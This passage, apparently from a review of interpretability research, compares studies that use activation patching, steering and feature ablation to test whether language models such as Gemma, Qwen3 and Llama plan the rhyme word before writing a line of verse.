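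A stricter version of the experiment isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads. The researchers first replaced only the activation at the rhyme word and recorded each head's resulting output at the newline. They then ran the original prompt again and inserted only those recorded outputs. With five heads, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and the feed-forward modules at the newline had no effect.

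The exact number of heads is uncertain. Sets of five to nine heads gave rates between 44% and 57%, and with five prompt pairs those differences could easily be noise. There is much stronger evidence that a handful of heads accounts for most of the effect.

This result also shows that the explanations based on attention and on use can both be true. In Gemma-3-27B, attention copies the rhyme from the rhyme word to the newline, and the model then uses the copy. In the other models, attention may make the same kind of copy, but later computation doesn't seem to use it.

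The copied activation at the newline could encode "the first line ended in *fear*", "the next line should rhyme with *fear*" or "the next line will end in *appear*". It is still uncertain which, because a patch transfers everything in the activation and any of the three would redirect the rhyme. Only the third is a plan for a particular word, like the "rabbit" features in Haiku.

### Where the studies disagree

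By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call implicit planning a universal mechanism and report it in 23 open models, starting at 1 billion parameters. They used the same kind of steering as Ma and Rui, at either the rhyme word or the newline, with 85 training lines and 20 test lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the original one.

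The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions. For each model and pair of sounds, Maar and colleagues report the layer and position where steering worked best. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen3 and Llama models. They didn't test Gemma 2.

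Changing a model's rhyme by editing the activation at the rhyme word is weak evidence of planning. In the lowest layers, that activation represents little besides the word itself, so editing it is much like typing a different word into the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then produce a different rhyme, whether it plans the line or improvises. The newline is more informative because it contains no rhyming word, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier tokens.

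Maar and colleagues found better evidence in the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards a rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure such changes, they removed the first line and the last word of the second and let the model fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. After steering, it belonged to the new family about as often.

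Topic could explain part of the unsteered result. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about stars more likely, and a line about stars often ends in "light" or "bright" even if the model does not choose words for their rhyme. The steered result is more convincing because the first line stays the same, although the steering vector may also encode some of the meaning of the words used to build it.

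Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of adaptation in Qwen3 models and found little. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. Qwen3-14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of 60%. To see whether the middle of the line had adapted, they removed the last word and let the steered model finish both the original line and the new one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the new wording didn't make that rhyme more likely.

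Maar and colleagues' test can detect a weaker adaptation in the line's wording than Hanna and Ameisen's can. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so the steering could produce the new rhyme regardless of the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had to infer the rhyme from the remaining words alone.

That influence may start late in the line. In most of the Qwen3-14B couplets that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model began the second line without much planning. Near the end, features that mark the approaching line break made it attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads with a similar role, which attend to the rhyme word and the newline throughout the second line but usually affect the next word only towards the end. A model that works this way can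 still prepare a phrase like "in a golden light" two or three words ahead.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same line about the carrot to Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in which Maar and colleagues report planning. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met their criteria for planning at any point before the last word. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final step, where they combined with features for sounds such as "et". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised.

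They tested only one poem, and their criteria count a feature only if it promotes the exact word that comes later. A model that represents the upcoming rhyme sound but not a specific word would fail that test. Maar and colleagues found that the models they examined seem to represent the sound better than the word. When they tried to steer a line towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

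The studies therefore looked in different places for different things:

| Study | Where the researchers intervened | What they count as planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | The rhyme word or the newline, whichever worked better | Steering changes the rhyme and the words leading up to it |
| Ma and Rui | The rhyme word and the newline, separately | A patch redirects the rhyme, with the newline as the decisive case |
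| Hanna and Ameisen | The end of the first line | A representation causes the rhyme, and the earlier words make it easier to reach |
| Nainani and colleagues | Every position where a feature for the later word was active | Removing a feature for the exact word changes the next token, a token in between and the word itself |

Most of the disagreement comes from how planning is defined. Small models plan if planning means keeping a rhyme sound available and adjusting the last few words to it. Under a stricter definition, where the model chooses a word at the line break and writes the whole line towards it, the evidence is good for Haiku, suggestive for Gemma 3 27B and weak for the other models. The studies leave open the factual question of how early in the line the wording begins to adapt. The test that omits the first line could answer this if it were run on text cut off after each successive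 word.

### When a patch changes nothing

Jacopin ran a more thorough patching test on Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. Replacing the newline activation at every layer with the one from the other poem changed the rhyme to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference within chance. The activations from the two poems did differ, so the newline encoded something about the last word.

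Jacopin reports that the smallest redirection rate the test could detect was 1.4%, a limit that few studies with null results state. Only 357 of the 1,260 unpatched lines (28%) had the expected rhyme, so if the newline fully controlled the rhyme, a patch should redirect roughly 28% of the lines. The test could have detected an effect one-twentieth as large, so the null result is strong evidence that a newline patch alone doesn't control the rhyme in these poems.

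In a separate experiment, Jacopin injected the word "around" at the newline and let the model write the whole line. It became the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The number of lines ending in the matching rhyme also rose from 21 to 38, but many of them repeated "around". With lines excluded if the word had already appeared before the end, the count instead fell from 20 to 4. This kind of check is needed when the injected word can satisfy the score by itself.

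Jacopin describes a plan at the newline as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". One reason for caution is that a model can store the same information in two places. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the rhyme word, the newline or both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but could no longer rhyme properly when both were.

Even in the model where a newline patch works, the newline isn't indispensable. Another model might store a usable copy of the rhyme at the newline but use the rhyme word instead whenever the two conflict. A patch creates this conflict because it changes only the copy at the newline. Blocking attention to the rhyme word in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would show whether that copy is enough on its own.

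A plan could also be spread over several tokens. Ma and Rui patched individual tokens in the second line at all layers and found no effect, but patching one token at a time might leave enough of the plan intact in the others. Patching the newline and the first few words of the second line together would be a better test.

Patching also detects only information that differs between the two prompts. If the model plans to write a short line, or to end it with a noun, that plan may be the same after "fright" and after "fear". Swapping the activations would then leave the plan unchanged, so the test would miss it even if the model relied on it throughout the line.
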